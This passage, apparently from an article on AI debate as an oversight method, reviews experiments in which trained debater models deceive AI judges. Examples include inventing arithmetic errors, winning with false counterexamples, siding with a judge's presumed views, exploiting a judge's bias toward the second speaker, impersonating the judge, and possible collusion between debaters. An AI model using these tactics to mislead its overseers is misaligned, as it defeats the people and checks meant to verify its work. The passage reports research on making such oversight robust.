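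### Telling a model to lie

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and finish with a wrong answer. At first she was as clumsy as the models in the code debates. One problem asked for the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, differ from one another and from the number itself. Alice tried five cases, showed that none of them worked, and then gave 1,024 as the answer instead of 4,096. On other problems she revealed her instructions in the solution.

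As training went on, Alice ignored the instruction to lie and solved the problems properly, apparently because that was an easier way to win. This is encouraging, but the opponent doesn't fully explain the change, since it also happened when Alice worked alone. An instruction to lie is also much easier to override than a learned tendency to lie. Unlike Alice, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training when instructed to mislead a weakened judge, and the judge kept believing him.

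### Selecting from thousands of arguments

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied debate training without training any models. They used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results.

The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side put more effort into winning. If an argument ranks r-th from the bottom of N arguments, best-of-n sampling picks it with probability

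(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The judge's favorite of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being picked when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20.

On the programming questions, choosing solutions that the judge liked made the solver less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the formal proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal hurt. More rounds therefore made judges harder to fool in most of these tests.

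Picking stronger critiques made almost no difference overall. Kenton and colleagues concluded otherwise, because in their early experiments a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave no benefit. Both findings could be right, since a solver can learn to get past a fixed critic during a long training run, but choosing among 50 solutions gives it little chance to adapt. The Arcadia researchers also say their method is too noisy to detect a small benefit from better critics.

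In one example, a critique won with a false statement. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network of N arms, each M points long, starting from the center. The proposed formula was wrong. The critic tested it on two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and incorrectly said that the right figure was 4. The judge then gave the solution essentially no chance of being right.

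The correct figure is actually 5. The first move reaches one end and the second returns to the center. From there, let x be the average number of further moves needed to reach the other end. Half of the time one move is enough, and half of the time the walker goes back to the first end, returns, and starts again:

x = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + x), so x = 3

The formula fails on this case, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it was persuaded by false evidence. Arcadia Alignment classed the critique as a successful counterexample. In a less successful critique of the same program, the critic had tried the same case, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the formula matched. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of surviving that critique. An exact number seems to have persuaded this judge, whether right or wrong.

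Honest critics had a problem too: they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. They did this because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning to save money. The honest debater in "Jupiter's Joke" lost credibility in a similar way, by making a careless mistake before the point that mattered.

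### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who receive criticism from an untrained critic that is free to agree with the solver. They measured how well the judges told correct answers from incorrect ones using macro-F1, which gives both groups equal weight. They also measured how often judges who reached the right verdict had tested the answer themselves instead of summarizing what the debaters said.

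| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge tested the answer, no critic | Judge tested the answer, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

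The last two differences could easily be chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

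When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, with the correct answers, it learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge that they were wrong.

The second condition seems especially important once training rewards critics for winning. Untrained critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, particularly on the visual puzzles, and seldom invented objections, so a judge who believed them would rarely reject a correct answer. Bob learned to object to nearly everything, and a judge who believed him would keep rejecting correct answers. Testing a judge with an untrained critic therefore doesn't show how well the judge would perform with a trained one.

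This may also explain why rebuttals didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' experiments but did help the weakened judge at DeepMind. In the three successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same with and without rebuttals. Rebuttals may be most useful when the critic is bluffing.

### Arguing against their own beliefs

These experiments define a false answer by an answer key, regardless of what the model believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. The researchers asked four models each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

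Each model then read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, and chose a side to defend. Models often abandoned their own view for the side the judge seemed to favor, but they rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge. People also tailor their arguments to an audience, but a debater who has been assigned an answer can't switch to a more popular one.

The models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated the ones that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

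That conclusion seems too strong. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually picked the same side of a question whichever models were arguing (about 85% of the time in debates). If it shared many of the debaters' views, they would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if they argued no better. The judge also had instructions to be objective, so the experiment didn't test whether flattering a biased judge would have worked. The judge usually favored whichever model spoke second, which a debater could also learn to exploit.

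### How the tactics compare with human ones

Most of the six families have some counterpart among AI debaters, though often a cruder one.

| Family | Closest behavior in AI debaters | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | None reported in the training experiments | Hardly tested |
| Evasion and shifting meaning | Quibbling over wording; calling a program's rule "abstract" | Good |
| Oversized arguments | Very long critiques when there was no word limit | Good for sheer volume, untested for hidden flaws |
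| Pretended doubt | Declaring a problem flawed; hinting at an error without naming one | Partial |
| Manipulated trust | False accusations; agreeing first and attacking last | Good |
| Playing on the judge | Confident tone and capital letters; choosing the judge's side | Good |

Pretended doubt is only a partial match because the debaters' instructions may explain some of it. In one debate, Alice had solved an equation correctly, and Bob asked the judge to look very carefully at one of her calculations without saying what was wrong. This looks like a deliberate attempt to create doubt, but one version of Bob's instructions told him to do this whenever he couldn't find a mistake, so he may not have learned it by trying to win.

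Impersonating the judge has no real human counterpart. A lawyer can't deliver the verdict in the judge's voice, but an AI judge reads the whole debate as text, including any part where a debater pretends to be someone else.

The other new feature is that one trick can work on many questions, whereas a human liar has to invent a new false account for each story. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, she got worse at solving new ones, but her ability to persuade the judge transferred more easily. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. A trained model can therefore learn one habit that works on almost every question, even if it never learns the careful, story-specific deceptions that won debates in New York.

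Several important human tactics had little chance to appear in these training experiments. In mathematics, the judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution, so a debater can't cut a quotation misleadingly or hide an unfavorable study. Word limits on critics left them little room for long arguments with a hidden flaw, though Alice's own solutions had no such limit. The experiments also didn't test collusion, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned AI debaters could work together to fool the judge.

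The trained debaters all faced AI judges, so some of their tactics might fail with people. Bob's capital letters would probably have irritated the New York judge who voted against a debater for using emojis. A model trained against human judges would have a reason to learn subtler tactics, which are also harder to find. Kenton and colleagues relied partly on automated reviews of the transcripts, where a misleading choice of true statements is harder to spot than bold text or an invented quotation. They say they don't fully understand which hacking behaviors debate prevents.
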